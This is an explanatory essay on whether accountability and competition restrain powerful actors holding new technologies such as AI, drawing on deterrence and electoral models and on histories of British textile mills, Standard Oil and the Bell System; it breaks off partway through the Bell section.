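# Accountability and competition as checks on powerful actors who hold new technologies

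## What does it mean to say that accountability and competition check the powerful?

Accountability and competition can both limit what companies and governments do with power. An accountable company or ministry has to answer to someone who can punish it. A company or state with competitors can lose customers, workers or allies to them, or face a rival strong enough to resist it. People often cite both as reassurance when a new technology gives a few actors unusual power. They argue, roughly, that earlier technologies also gave somebody a large advantage, that overseers and rivals limited that advantage, and that they will do the same with artificial intelligence.

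Accountability and competition are supposed to prevent exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. On the philosopher Mikhail Valdman's view, which *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) discusses, the exploiter extracts excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse the offer. Suppose a car breaks down at night on an empty road, and the only tow-truck driver for fifty miles asks ten times the usual fee. The motorist agrees, and she is better off paying than sleeping in the car. The driver still exploits her, because the extra profit comes from her inability to refuse. A government that reads its citizens' letters also exploits them, though it makes them no offer. Defined broadly enough to cover both cases, exploitation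 means using a capability to gain at the expense of people who cannot effectively refuse.

Competition means that other actors can win away customers, workers or allies, or can match and resist a capability. A second tow truck nearby would bring down the towing fee, unless the two drivers had agreed on a price. Between states, armies of similar strength check each other in the same way.

Accountability works through a third party. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition: an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a city licenses tow trucks, for example, a motorist can complain to the licensing office, which can call the driver in, hear his explanation and suspend his licence. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, so transparency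 alone is not enough. A driver who displays an excessive fee on his truck is transparent, but nobody has held him to account. Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective because actors explain their conduct afterwards, although the prospect of having to explain it can prevent some of it. A city can remedy an excessive towing fee by ordering a refund, but it is less clear how it could remedy a decade of secret surveillance.

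### From Madison to Galbraith

In February 1788 a New York newspaper printed James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, one of a series of essays defending the proposed US Constitution. Madison assumed that people in office would try to extend their power. He wanted to make each branch of government independent, and to give the people who ran it the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A legislator who defends the legislature against the president is also defending his own importance, so the arrangement does not depend on his being a good man. Madison thought people set rival interests against each other in this way in private affairs as well as public ones.

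His scheme already combined accountability with rivalry. He called dependence on the people the "primary control" on government and treated the separation of powers as an extra precaution. He also argued that an oppressive majority would be hard to form in a large republic with many interests and sects, whereas he expected factions to form one repeatedly in a place as small as Rhode Island.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied the idea to the economy in *American Capitalism* (1952). He pointed out that in textbook competition sellers restrain one another, because a mill owner who overcharges loses customers to one who does not. By the middle of the twentieth century, a few very large firms dominated many American industries and had mostly stopped competing on price. In the chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that a different restraint, which he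 called countervailing power, had developed on the opposite side of the market, among the customers, suppliers and workers who dealt with these firms.

Galbraith's clearest case was steel. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked twelve-hour days and seventy-two-hour weeks, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. A customer who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere, but a worker normally could not move and needed work. Galbraith argued that the companies' power brought the steelworkers' union into being, because it gave workers both a reason to organise and something worth winning. He explained the rise of the big retail chains the same way. A chain could force a manufacturer's price down by threatening to make the product itself, or simply by leaving the manufacturer unsure whether the next order would come.

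Madison's checks had to be designed, argued over and written into a constitution. Galbraith thought countervailing power would generally appear by itself, since power on one side of a market creates both a need for power on the other side and a reward for building it. This is a much stronger claim, and he qualified it by saying that countervailing power needs some capacity to organise. It had not developed in house-building, where small builders bought materials from powerful suppliers. Car and oil companies had escaped it by controlling their own distribution. It also stopped working during inflation, when sellers had more buyers than they could serve and no reason to make concessions to any one of them. Half a century later he conceded that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

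### The claim applied to AI

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people mostly help and harm one another through roles, such as employer and employee, landlord and tenant, or opposing armies, and that competition limits the harm in each. Other armies restrain an army, and a tenant can leave a bad landlord. AI systems will help and harm people through the same roles as they take some of them over, so AI makes matters worse only if it makes competition less effective. Hanson sees little reason to expect that, because a clever AI will face other clever AIs and humans will have AI advisers. He adds that people have lived for centuries among firms and governments far more intelligent than any individual, and do not seem much worse off for it.

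In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson writes that the most likely future looks like lawful capitalism. Many organisations supply many AIs, and they are "pushed by law and competition" to make them behave civilly and give customers more of what they want. When a system misbehaves, its maker and customers suffer most of the harm, so both have reason to test and monitor it. Where outsiders might suffer more than the maker, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

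Some governments and writers would go further and rely mostly on the market to check powerful actors. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a libertarian position, associated with the writer Adam Thierer, in which the state would enforce existing laws, help industry regulate itself and otherwise permit innovation. Hanson's argument also supports government restraint, but requires somewhat less of it.

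Hanson is mainly answering people who fear that AI systems will escape their owners' control, but the worry about exploitation concerns owners who perfectly control their systems and use them against somebody else. His examples of armies and landlords apply well enough to that worry, but his point about customers applies poorly, because the customer for a surveillance system is the police force and the person under surveillance never had a choice of supplier. Hanson does allow that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, or hurt everyone a little through pollution, but he calls such cases rare.

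The argument also depends on AI advancing as most technologies have, gradually and with many similarly able suppliers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, doubts this. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she accepts that a subtle system of laws, norms and rival powers keeps power-seeking in check today. But she says this system "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds", and she does not think anyone can assume it will still work once a few actors use vast amounts of AI labour to compete for power. Change might come too fast for institutions to respond, or people might not be able to see what was happening. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect power to concentrate only within the range already seen in history.

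The notes published as *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, which build on ideas from the researcher Nora Ammann, argue that losing one check might matter more than it seems, because weakening any check makes the others easier to weaken. They group today's checks into formal ones such as courts and elections, the spread of money and military force among many actors, and softer ones such as access to information. A court order against a company has less effect if nobody else has the money or force to back it up, and voters who cannot find out what the company did will not demand the order.

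### Who holds advanced AI

So the disagreement depends partly on how many actors hold the technology and how nearly equal they are. Frontier developers are the organisations that build the most capable AI models of their time. There are only a few, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They generally keep their models on their own computers and sell access, so they can decide who may use a model and for what, and can use it themselves before anyone else.

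Governments regulate developers and also buy their systems for armies, police and offices. A ministry that might have overseen a developer becomes, as its customer, another powerful actor with something to gain. The two roles have already come into conflict in the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

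Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, the maker cannot take the model back or raise its price, so users have an alternative to the frontier developers. How good that alternative is depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The maker also has little control over what users do with the model.

All of these actors need chips and data centres, whose ownership is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A start-up that wants to challenge Google with an open-weight model may well rent its computers from Google. By Madison's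 reasoning about numbers, this looks more like Rhode Island than his large republic, though it is still far from a single ruler.

### Three tests

Many historical episodes could support the claim that accountability and competition check the powerful, but an episode counts as evidence only if three questions about it have good answers.

- Did a check act? A law on the books or a rival across the border is not enough. Someone has to have imposed a cost, or made a threat credible enough to change what the powerful actor did.
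- Did it act before the damage was done, or before the power was entrenched?
- Whom did it protect?

Galbraith's own cases show why the last two are needed. If he is right that the union ended the worst treatment of steelworkers, it did so only after years of seventy-two-hour weeks, too late to help a man whose health had failed by 1921. The workers could still organise because the mills still needed them. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "entrenched" for something worse, a self-reinforcing order that people can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse. A slow check can repair much ordinary damage, but it cannot undo an order that has become entrenched before it acts.

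The retail chains clearly forced manufacturers to lower their prices, but Snyder notes in *Countervailing Power* (2008) that economists disputed from the start whether shoppers gained. He adds that later models with competing retailers suggest that more countervailing power can even raise consumer prices. The American Antitrust Institute's *Countervailing Power* (2020) argues that when both sides of a market have become concentrated, the firms on both sides share an incentive to exclude rivals and charge higher prices. Two powerful firms can therefore restrain each other and still both profit at the public's expense. Whether the public gains is also a question when the powerful actors are states.

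### Why the record is hard to read

The cases that people remember are a biased sample. An abuse usually enters the history books because a journalist, a court or a rival exposed it, so the record over-represents occasions when some check was at least partly working and omits exploitation that nobody noticed. It also under-represents cases where accountability prevented abuse. For Bovens, accountability depends on the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, and an official who behaves well because he expects questions causes no scandal. Nobody knows how large either group of missing cases is.

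Hanson himself, discussing the fear of change in general, raises the possibility that people have benefited from past change because "maybe we just got lucky". A civilisation that had been unlucky enough to be destroyed would not be here to look back. Even a long run of good outcomes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least about the rare disasters that would have ended the run.

Choosing examples after the fact makes the problem worse. Galbraith complained that critics seized on exceptions to his theory, and replied that the same method could disprove competition by finding a single monopoly. He was right, but by the same reasoning one strong union does not establish a general tendency. He also pointed out that other economists drew their textbook examples from periods of weak demand and dismissed inflation as abnormal, though inflation was when his own mechanism failed.

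To say that a check worked is also to say that things would have gone worse without it, and nobody observed what would have happened. Steelworkers' hours, for example, might have fallen anyway as the country grew richer. Economists can sometimes address this problem by comparing many similar markets. Snyder describes studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services which found that large buyers won discounts only where several suppliers competed, and not where they faced a monopoly. This counts against the idea that organised buyers can replace competition among sellers. But the studies depended on having markets of both kinds to compare, and there has been only one nuclear age, so the effect of checks on nuclear weapons can't be tested in the same way.

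With so few cases, a single outcome can support opposite lessons. Hadshar's example is Norway, which became rich from oil and stayed democratic, while many oil states are autocracies. Perhaps the strong institutions it had before the oil protected it. Or perhaps it never depended on oil enough to be in danger, since by her rough figures oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and about 70 percent in the Gulf states. If institutions protected Norway, a well-run democracy that came to draw nearly all its revenue from AI might also stay democratic, but if Norway was safe only because it depended less on oil, that democracy might be in danger.

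## How can an overseer or a rival restrain someone who holds a powerful technology?

Take a company that can make money by harming people and cares about nothing else. It will hold back only if it expects the harm to cost it more than it earns. Let G be the gain, p the chance that someone detects the conduct, q the chance that detection leads to punishment, F the penalty, r the company's yearly discount rate and T the number of years before it has to pay. The company holds back when

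$$G < \frac{p \times q \times F}{(1+r)^T}$$

The denominator is there because a payment due later is less of a burden than the same payment due now. A company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money needs to set aside only about $39 million today to pay $100 million in ten years.

Suppose a firm could gain $10 million by selling records it promised to keep private. It puts the chance of discovery at 50 percent, the chance that a court then punishes it at 40 percent, and the penalty at $100 million. If it had to pay at once, the expected penalty would be $20 million, and the firm would keep its promise. If the case takes ten years and the firm discounts at 10 percent a year, the expected penalty falls to $7.7 million in present value, so the firm sells the records. To deter it, the court would have to raise the penalty to about $130 million or finish the case within about seven years.

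The chemical company DuPont faced a choice of this kind in 1984. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from internal documents that emerged in litigation. DuPont used a toxic chemical, PFOA, to make Teflon, and had just learned that it was in the drinking water of nearby communities. An incinerator would have cut the emissions for a total of $18.8 million in 1984 money. The executives decided against it and doubled production. DuPont began paying significant sanctions thirty-three years later, and Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984. Not building the incinerator therefore made financial sense if the executives thought the chance of being caught and punished was below 19 percent. A deliberately low estimate of the health costs to 70,000 neighbours is $369 million, almost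 twenty times the cost of the incinerator.

Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind, and the documents contain no clear evidence that they consciously chose to harm anyone. But they called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they probably expected a large penalty if the truth came out.

The inequality treats p as fixed, which makes oversight look more effective than it is. US law relied on chemical companies to report damaging information about their own products, which gave them a reason not to look for it. Shapira and Zingales point out that heavier penalties may increase the incentive to hide information. The executives also had less to fear than the company, because by the time the news surfaced, those who had taken part in the decision had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

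The chance of punishment, q, also combines the probabilities of several separate steps. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability much as Bovens does, but as a chain of five steps from the forum's request for an explanation to the sanction. If a case gets through each step 80 percent of the time, only about a third of cases end in a sanction. Kun's chain also lets the forum go back and ask for more, so real cases are more complicated than this calculation, but a forum that is fairly good at every step can still punish fairly rarely.

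A rival can change the inequality in two ways. It can impose the penalty itself by retaliating, which needs no court and may take hours instead of decades. It can also reduce the gain, since an attacker wins less from a well-defended neighbour and a seller gains less from raising prices when customers can buy from another seller nearby.

### Elections

Voters cannot fine a minister. They can only refuse to re-elect him, so his penalty is the loss of whatever the next term would have brought. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, works out how much restraint this threat can produce. His politician overpays the government's suppliers and recovers part of the overpayment as private income. He will give up some of that income now only if

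$$\text{income given up now} < e^{-r\tau} \times (\text{maximum extra income} + \text{salary} - \text{outside pay})$$

where τ is the length of a term in years and the amounts are yearly. The right-hand side is what he would lose by being out of office next term, discounted because the loss comes one term later.

Suppose a politician's salary equals what he could earn elsewhere, and he could make an extra $200,000 a year if unrestrained. With four-year terms and a discount rate of 5 percent, voters can push his extra income down to about $36,000 a year before he would rather take everything and lose the election. With eight-year terms, the limit is about $66,000. In a term he knows is his last, he takes the full $200,000.

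A new technology might increase what an unrestrained politician could take. If surveillance powers doubled that amount to $400,000, the politician with four-year terms could keep about $72,500, twice as much as before. His share would stay at 18 percent because he would also have more to lose. But Barro assumes that the incumbent has no influence over how elections are run, and surveillance powers could give him that influence.

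*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) drops Barro's assumption that voters know exactly what the politician did. They see only results, which depend on his effort and on conditions he doesn't control, and they re-elect him if results reach a target. He sees the conditions first, then either does just enough to reach the target or gives up. Suppose keeping office is worth 10 units of effort to him and the target is 5. In normal conditions he makes the effort. If conditions are so bad that each unit of effort yields only 0.4 units of results, he would need 12.5 units, which is more than office is worth to him, so he does nothing and loses. Voters therefore do best with a target high enough that he can't coast but not so high that he often gives up.

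Ferejohn thought voters should set the same performance target every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his derivation. A politician works harder now if he expects re-election to be easier later, so voters do better to start strict and become more lenient. In the example they solve, the chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and rises towards 68 percent. Voters' leniency towards a long-serving incumbent is therefore not by itself evidence that electoral control has failed.

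In Ferejohn's model, challengers restrain the incumbent only by being available as replacements. Voters ignore their promises because any challenger would behave like the incumbent once in office, but voters couldn't credibly threaten to dismiss the incumbent if nobody were ready to take over. The threat is also weaker if the loser expects to return soon, so Ferejohn finds that voters have less control when two parties alternate in office.

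He also found that voters who each look after only themselves can lose all control over the incumbent. Suppose three districts each demand 10 units of spending for their votes. The incumbent needs only two of them, so the third gets nothing and would do better to ask for 9. One of the others is then left out and asks for 8, and the bidding continues down to zero. Voters can avoid this by judging the incumbent on results for the whole country, but they have to agree to do so and then resist his offers to individual districts.

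Ferejohn also notes that a known final term can undermine voters' control over earlier terms. If voters know that they can't control a politician in his final term, they have no reason to elect him to it. Knowing this, he has no reason to behave in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids the problem by assuming that the game has no known end, as when a party outlives its leaders and disciplines them in its own interest.

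### Customers and workers who can leave

When a customer leaves, the company loses her business without anyone having to prove anything. If a company makes $10 of profit on each customer and finds a way to take another $2 from each, it gains only if fewer than one in six leave. The same calculation applies to an employer who cuts wages. In Galbraith's account, the steelworkers mostly could not leave before they had a union, so the mills had little reason to fear losing them.

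Competition works well as a check when a fault is obvious and affects the buyer. Kun gives the example of networking equipment makers, who submit their products for compatibility testing because nobody will buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices.

The harm might be hidden. If the hotspot also secretly copied its owner's messages to an advertiser, she would have no reason to return it, and the manufacturer could take its extra $2 without losing any customers.

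The harm might instead fall on outsiders, such as DuPont's neighbours, who drank PFOA in their tap water whether or not they bought Teflon pans. DuPont set strict exposure limits for its employees and moved women of child-bearing age out of the PFOA unit after a study of birth defects, but the memo of the 1984 meeting contains no discussion of a safe limit for the community. Several things could explain the difference, including the law, but one is surely that a factory depends on its workers and not on the people downstream.

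Finally, every competitor might benefit from the same harmful practice. If all the banks in a town sell their customers' records, switching banks doesn't protect a customer. A bank that stopped would lose income that its rivals still earned, and it would attract no new customers unless they could check that it had stopped. Models of AI races describe a similar pressure to give up safety.

### The price of silence

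Courts, voters and customers can restrain a powerful actor only if they know what it did, so the actor may find it easier to suppress that information than to change its behaviour. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, study when a government can do this by paying the press. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer comes under the control of those it is meant to oversee.

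In their model, several news outlets hold proof that the government is bad. An outlet that publishes the proof earns money from its audience, which it shares with any others that publish. One report is enough to inform the voters, so paying outlets to stay silent helps the government only if they all do.

Suppose an exclusive story would earn a news outlet $10 million, and re-election is worth $35 million to the government. An outlet that expects its rivals to keep quiet will demand at least $10 million for its silence, because it could publish the story alone. Each of four outlets would demand this much, even though they would earn only $2.5 million each if all four published. The government would pay $30 million to silence three outlets, but silencing four would cost $40 million, more than re-election is worth, so it pays nobody and the story comes out.

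In general, the government buys the press when

$$n \times \tau \times a < V$$

where n is the number of outlets, a is what an exclusive would earn, V is the value of re-election and τ is now what it costs the government to get one dollar to an outlet. Laws against bribery raise τ. If each dollar delivered costs $1.20, even three outlets cost $36 million and the government can no longer afford them. Ownership matters too. Should one person buy all four outlets, the government has a single seller of silence to deal with, and the price could drop back to $10 million.

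The model fits some rough cross-country data. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, corruption was higher and the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. They warn against inferring causation from this, and long-serving rulers may have had more time to acquire newspapers.

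Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed judges, politicians and broadcasters, kept receipts and filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes. Most politicians got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and judges usually got somewhat less. The most popular television channel got $1.5 million a month. Fujimori's party was only ten votes short of a majority in Congress, and Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so none of them could demand much. But he needed every widely watched television channel, which let each owner set a high price.

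Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a small cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 it began repeatedly showing a video of him paying a congressman to change sides. The other channels eventually followed, and the government collapsed. McMillan and Zoido acknowledge that television owners may have cost more to bribe than judges partly because they were richer. Channel N's owners may also have valued their reputation too highly to sell at any price, a possibility that Besley and Prat's formula leaves out.

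The Peruvian case also shows how weakening one check weakens the rest, as the notes on extreme power concentration claim. When another channel broadcast reports about Montesinos, the government stripped its owner of his citizenship, and a compliant judge handed the channel to friendlier shareholders. Honest judges would have struggled to expose corrupt colleagues through a press that Montesinos had bought.

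Three imperfect checks may be worth little more than one if they all rely on the same source of information. If each missed half of all abuses, and missed them independently, only one abuse in eight would get past all three. But at DuPont, the lawsuits, the regulator and the company's reputation all depended on information that DuPont controlled, and all three failed together for decades.

### Why no one actor took over

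All these models take the number of outlets, parties or sellers as given. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considered in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power* why any field still has several competitors. With economies of scale, an actor with twice the resources of another makes more than twice the progress, so a year later it might have 2.02 times as much. If nothing interferes, the largest actor ends up controlling everything. A two-to-one lead that grew by 1 percent a year would become four to one in seventy years and more than a hundred to one in four centuries.

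Over many centuries, no company or empire has taken over all the others. Buterin attributes this to two forces that worked against scale. The first is that large organisations are inefficient, because their departments pursue conflicting interests and communication gets harder with size and distance. The second is that technology spreads, as workers take their knowledge to new employers, competitors take products apart, and poorer countries copy richer ones. In the arithmetic above, these forces together only have to shrink the ratio by more than 1 percent a year to keep the leader from pulling away.

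Buterin thinks both forces have weakened. Automation lets a few people run an operation that once needed a large and quarrelsome bureaucracy. Faster progress also leaves less time for others to catch up. If everything moved ten times as fast, a two-to-one lead would grow to four to one in seven years instead of seventy. Products can also now spread without giving their users control over them. A mill owner who bought a loom could take it apart, alter it and perhaps build another. Someone who uses an online service gets only its output, on terms the provider can change at any time, and learns little about how to build a competing service. Diffusion in the full sense includes the ability to make and change a technology, so a count of users can greatly overstate it.

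The figure of 2.02 is only an illustration, and economies of scale may run out at some size in many industries. Open-weight AI models are a partial exception to the point about control because anyone can modify them, but they don't come with the data centres needed to train the next model. Buterin's proposals therefore aim to spread control as well as use.

### Five conditions for a check

The models leave a check with five ways to fail, and so with five conditions that matter for whether it works.

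- People can see the conduct. If the chance of detection is zero, no penalty deters and no customer leaves. Ferejohn's voters manage without seeing what the politician does, but they do see results.
- Someone can impose a cost. A court, an electorate or a rival has to be able to hurt the actor, and the actor must not be able to buy it off for less than the gain, as the government could with three outlets.
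- Alternatives exist. Customers need another seller and voters need another candidate. The alternative must also behave differently, or at least fear dismissal, which the banks in the example did not.
- The powerful still need other people. A company loses nothing when people leave who never brought it any profit. Likewise, a strike or a mutiny is a threat only to someone who depends on the workers or the soldiers.
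- Action comes in time. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, but an actor can also use the delay to take control of the court or the election, after which the chance of punishment may never recover.

Not every check needs all five conditions. A hostile army can restrain a state that does not need its soldiers, and a court can fine a monopoly whose customers have nowhere else to go. Strength on one condition can also make up for weakness on another, within limits. If only one abuse in a hundred is punished, a penalty of more than a hundred times the gain would still deter in theory. But few companies could pay it, and raising a penalty beyond the amount that would bankrupt a company gives that company no further reason to avoid the abuse.

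## Did rivals, courts and regulators stop companies from exploiting new technologies?

Companies have often used new technologies at other people's expense, and have often been restrained in the end. Five episodes from business history illustrate what restrained them, how long it took and who was better off afterwards. They also show how checks work and where they fail, but not how often they work, because all five cases are famous.

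### Textile machinery

In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin a hundred pounds of raw cotton into yarn. By about 1795 British mills could do it in 300. Spinners lost work, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), but the cheap yarn needed weaving, and for about twenty years people who wove at home on handlooms earned good money. Then factory owners began to install power looms. A handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed at around 120. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

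Power looms probably did not cause the whole fall. Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn, and many people had taken it up while it paid well.

The weavers had no way to resist. They could not move to the factories, which employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. Fewer than one man in ten could vote. The law forbade workers to bargain together, but nobody prosecuted employers in the same area for agreeing not to hire each other's former workers. When some 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand parliamentary reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force.

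Competition among mill owners helped people who bought cloth more than the weavers who made it. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), an opinion piece from an American think tank, argues that mill owners could not keep the gains from machinery because rivals with the same machines forced them to cut prices. Cotton cloth did get much cheaper, but many of the buyers who benefited were abroad, since cotton goods made up 42 percent of British exports by 1814–16. A weaver spent little of his income on clothes, so cheaper cloth did little to make up for losing more than half his pay.

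Economic historians disagree about whether British workers in general fared as badly. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Profits rose from about 20 percent of national income to over 40 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

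Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46 percent and got 39, but his more important objection is about which prices to use when adjusting wages. Suppose a man's weekly wage buys ten yards of cloth or ten loaves of bread. If the price of cloth halves and his pay stays the same, he costs the mill twenty yards of cloth a week but still takes home ten loaves. Adjusting wages by the price of what workers bought therefore shows how they lived, but finding out whether owners were taking a larger share requires adjusting wages by the price of what workers produced. Crafts did the second calculation and found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. Profits gained too, at the expense of landowners' rents. On this view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, at a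 little under 0.4 percent a year before 1830, while the population was growing faster than ever.

Historians still disagree about how much the average real wage grew. In 2021, Allen's *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* again described it as flat from 1770 to 1840, while other historians' estimates of its growth between 1780 and 1840 run as high as 46.5 percent. If Crafts is right, mill owners as a class did not take an unusual share from workers as a class. All the wage series show the collapse in weavers' wages, so that finding doesn't depend on who is right about the average.

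In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue from this period and many others that new machines do not automatically raise wages. According to Simon Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the book argues that ordinary people eventually gained partly because workers and citizens organised and forced the owners to share. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit a change in the technology itself, as railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work from about 1850 instead of just replacing old ones. They conclude that societies should push innovation towards tools that help workers, and away from automation. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, was not convinced that innovation needs such steering.

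The dates don't fit the political half of their explanation well. Real wages started to rise steadily around 1840, but many urban working men got the vote only in 1867, so votes can hardly have started the rise, though they may have kept it going. Allen's model explains the rise without politics. In it, high profits paid for investment, and once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages rose in line with productivity. If he is right, neither accountability nor competition had much to do with the improvement in the average worker's position.

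After unions became legal in 1824, organising gave employers a reason to need the organised workers less. Galbraith did not discuss this complication for his idea of countervailing power in the case of steel. When cotton spinners struck soon after legalisation, mill owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning machine that needed less skilled labour. He patented it in 1825, and spinners' pay fell. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, Aurich and Dittmar (2023) looked for the same pattern more widely by comparing strike reports in *The Times* with patents, by industry and year. After 1824, each extra report of a textile strike was associated with a further 7.6 percent more textile patents, even after they allowed for wages and output. The new inventions shifted towards jobs where workers had not organised. Women and low-paid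 workers gained from this relative to skilled men, so it was not a simple defeat for labour.

Parliament did more for children, though slowly. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, an Act of 1831 limited people under eighteen to twelve hours a day but provided no means of enforcement. The 1833 Act banned children under nine from textile mills, limited those aged nine to thirteen to 48 hours a week, and created four inspectors who could impose penalties. They had 4,000 mills to cover, or about 1,000 each, so an inspector who visited three every working day would have needed about a year to see them all. Many owners ignored the law. Parliament added rules on dangerous machinery in 1844 and a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847, but according to UK Parliament's history, it took further Acts to make the ten-hour day work.

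About sixty years passed between the first large spinning mills and the first law enforced by inspectors. The children it protected could not vote or strike. Men like Anthony Ashley-Cooper, a future earl who owed nothing to the mill owners, took up their case. Madison would have recognised this as one part of the elite restraining another.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined crude oil into kerosene for lamps. By the late 1870s it owned or leased about 90 percent of American refining capacity and controlled nearly all the pipelines that collected crude from the wells, so Pennsylvania drillers had to sell to Standard or find another way to move their oil.

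The company's share then fell for thirty years. Williamson, Andreano and Menezes (1966), in *The American Petroleum Industry*, put it at these levels:

| | 1880 | 1899 | 1906 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's share of US refining capacity | 90–95% | 82% | 70% | 64% |

The federal government sued to dissolve Standard Oil in 1906, as ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* recounts, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911. By the time of the suit, rivals had already taken between 20 and 25 percentage points of the market. At the pace of the five years before the break-up, Standard's share would have fallen below half in the early 1920s without a court order, though this estimate extends a straight line through only two data points.

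Standard Oil's rivals entered the market mostly because people kept finding oil in new places. Crude output roughly trebled between 1876 and 1882, largely because of the Bradford field in Pennsylvania. Standard could not build pipelines fast enough, and the surplus supported competitors such as Tidewater. After 1900 the big discoveries were on the Gulf Coast, in Oklahoma and in California. A small refinery was cheap to build, so anyone who could get crude could start one.

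Standard bought only about 10 percent of the Gulf Coast's oil, which left room for Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, later Texaco. Williamson and his co-authors give three reasons why Standard bought so little. The crude yielded little kerosene, Standard's managers expected better returns elsewhere, and they were wary of Texas, where the state had brought an antitrust action against Standard's main marketing affiliate. It is therefore hard to credit competition alone for the newcomers' success, because the state's court case helped to keep the dominant company out long enough for them to establish themselves.

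Standard's position also varied widely by product, which its falling share of refining capacity doesn't show. By 1906–11 it sold 31 percent of the country's fuel oil, down from about 85 percent in 1899, but it still sold 75 percent of the kerosene. A factory that burned oil could choose among many suppliers, while a family with a kerosene lamp probably still bought from Standard a generation after the company's peak. Despite the new rivals, a few large firms still dominated refining. In 1911 Standard, Gulf and the Texas Company together had at least 80 percent of the capacity.

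People dispute how badly Standard treated its customers in the meantime. The government accused it of extracting secret discounts from railways, selling below cost to ruin competitors, and spying. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, by a critic of the decision, argues that railways gave discounts to many large shippers, that researchers who looked for below-cost pricing found little evidence of it, and that Rockefeller relentlessly cut the cost of kerosene. He may well have harmed rival refiners much more than he harmed people who bought kerosene.

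The essay also criticizes the journalist Ida Tarbell, whose articles turned the public against Standard, for getting inside information from her brother, the treasurer of the rival Pure Oil. This is a fair reason to read her with care, but it also shows how competition and accountability can help each other. A competitor knows the industry and has good reason to talk, so courts and journalists learn things from it that they would struggle to find out themselves. Tarbell would not have had this source if Standard had still owned practically the whole industry.

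The Court split Standard into 34 companies, but Rockefeller and the other shareholders received stock in all of them, and his fortune rose from about $300 million to more than $900 million in under three years. Economists have tested several explanations for the rise without finding support for any. The break-up does seem to have had one benefit. A chemist at what became Standard Oil of Indiana had found a process that more than doubled the petrol obtained from a barrel of crude, but headquarters had called his plan to build it at full scale foolhardy. Once Indiana was independent, it went ahead, and the other successor companies and outside competitors later used the process.

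### The Bell System

In 1949 the US government sued to break up another near-monopoly, the Bell System, which provided 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of its long-distance ones. Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from a Bell manufacturer, Western Electric, so a rival who built a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to. The government also accused Bell of refusing to license its thousands of patents to competitors. Many of those patents came from Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor two years earlier.

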